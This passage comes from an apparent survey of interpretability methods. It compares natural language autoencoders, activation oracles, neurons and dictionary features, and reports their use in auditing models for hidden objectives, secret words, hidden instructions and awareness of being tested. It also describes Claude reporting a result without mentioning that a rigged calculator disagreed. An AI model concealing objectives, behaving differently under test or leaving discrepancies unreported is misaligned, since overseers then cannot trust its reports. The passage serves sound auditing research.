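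The difference in rates between tests and ordinary conversations is more informative than the rates themselves, because about 5% of transcripts would be flagged by accident if each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that steering Claude towards recognising tests raised the rate, while more realistic prompts lowered it or left it unchanged. However, on the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which Claude wrote that it was suspicious, so a low rate doesn't rule out awareness.

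To test NLAs against a known answer, Anthropic returned to the auditing game, in which a model has a hidden objective of pleasing reward models. AI agents with NLAs found the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data. Agents without NLAs succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools, including dictionaries. Neither the NLA nor the dictionary used the model's special training data. However, the NLA started from a copy of the model, whose weights already contained knowledge of the objective, so some of its advantage may come from bringing out that knowledge.

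The result also depended on the layer. NLAs for a later layer mentioned individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the reward models that linked them. When agents could search the documents that described those biases, searching worked well on its own and NLAs added nothing.

### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text Claude has read. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations. Statements that recurred in descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

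A false detail can improve the reconstruction if it conveys the right theme. For example, an activation might be (0.9, 0.4, 0), where the entries represent Korean history, the document the model has read, and a different document. If the reconstructor turns "a historical text" into (0.5, 0, 0), the squared error is 0.32. If a description that names the wrong document produces (0.9, 0, 0.1), the error is only 0.17, so the reward favours the false description.

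This agrees with an experiment in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted statements from descriptions. Deleting true statements harmed the reconstruction most, but deleting false ones relevant to the passage harmed it more than deleting unrelated ones. In their own models, the rate of false statements stayed roughly constant during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the procedure on three open models and found that descriptions contained more invented claims as reconstruction improved. Its modified method, Flow-NLA, limited but did not eliminate this increase.

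The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code, since they train together. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced reconstruction quality only slightly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes a stricter check that uses a separately trained reconstructor and judges each statement individually. It includes artificial stories in which researchers know exactly what every activation should contain.

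Even a true description that gives a good reconstruction may not explain behaviour. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the reconstructed activation comes from a model that has just read a description, while the original comes from a model that was reading the text itself. A description can make the two activations similar without showing how the original model will use the information.

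### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, such as "Is this statement true?" It builds on *LatentQA*, which trained a model on pairs of questions and answers about activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) broadened the training to include yes-or-no classification tasks, questions about a model's instructions, and prediction of the words before or after the activations.

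To give the oracle an activation v, they add it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder in the question:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

This keeps the direction of v but gives it the same length as h, so the oracle can receive activations of very different sizes. Training used about a million examples and took 10 hours on one high-end chip for a model with 8 billion parameters.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that withhold information. In one test, where a model gives hints about a secret word but never outputs it, the oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. For hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best alternative on three of four kinds of audit. The alternatives included methods that only exchange messages with the model. For each secret-keeping test,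 the researchers used separate validation data to choose the better of two questions for the oracle.

High scores on simpler tasks can be misleading. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle might reconstruct the original text from the activations and then answer from the text alone. Many answers about topic or sentiment could be produced this way, and a researcher could also get them by giving the text to an ordinary language model. Reconstruction can't easily explain the secret-word result, because the word doesn't appear in the text.

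Oracles also give unfounded answers, and the question can encourage this. If a researcher asks whether a model has inferred that its user is Russian, the oracle may guess, whereas an NLA has to mention Russian unprompted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change their oracles' scores by 10%. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check, and finds that an oracle's stated confidence barely predicts its accuracy.

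A negative answer is no more reliable, because an oracle may be unable to report a concept that a simple probe could detect. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between information present in an activation and information the oracle can put into words.

### Choosing between units and sentences

The methods differ most in how much they can express and how easily a researcher can catch a mistake.

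| Method | What it can express | How to check it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | The activity of each unit in an MLP | Predict activations on new text and remove the neuron | A broad label can hide other roles, weak activity or effects that depend on combinations |
| Dictionary features | A weighted sum of learned directions | Measure what the reconstruction loses and intervene on features | The dictionary may split, merge or omit the network's features |
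| NLA descriptions | Almost anything the verbalizer can put into words | Compare with the text, use another reconstructor and test edits | Plausible details may be false |
| Oracle answers | An answer to almost any question | Use cases with known answers, reworded questions and other methods | The oracle may guess from the question or infer the answer itself |

Neurons have the advantage of being exact parts of the network. Two researchers may describe a neuron differently, but they are studying the same unit, whereas two dictionaries can divide an activation in different ways. A description in words can express a relationship that would take many neurons or features to express, such as that the user's first language is probably Russian. It can also draw on information that isn't stored along a single direction.

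That flexibility has the same drawback as a powerful probe or an unrestricted translation between a network and an algorithm. The verbalizer is a whole language model, so it may work out something that the original model never did. This is less likely with neurons and dictionary features because they involve much simpler calculations, although people or language models can still add errors when they label them.

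The compute required also limits the use of text. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Probes and dictionaries need far less compute at that scale. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an NLA still works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its original model with little loss in reconstruction, so researchers don't have to train a new one for every small change.

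Researchers can use NLA descriptions to decide what to look for in an attribution graph. In one test, Claude used a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this. It showed features for numbers ending in 91 on the original problem, and it showed that this earlier calculation influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did.
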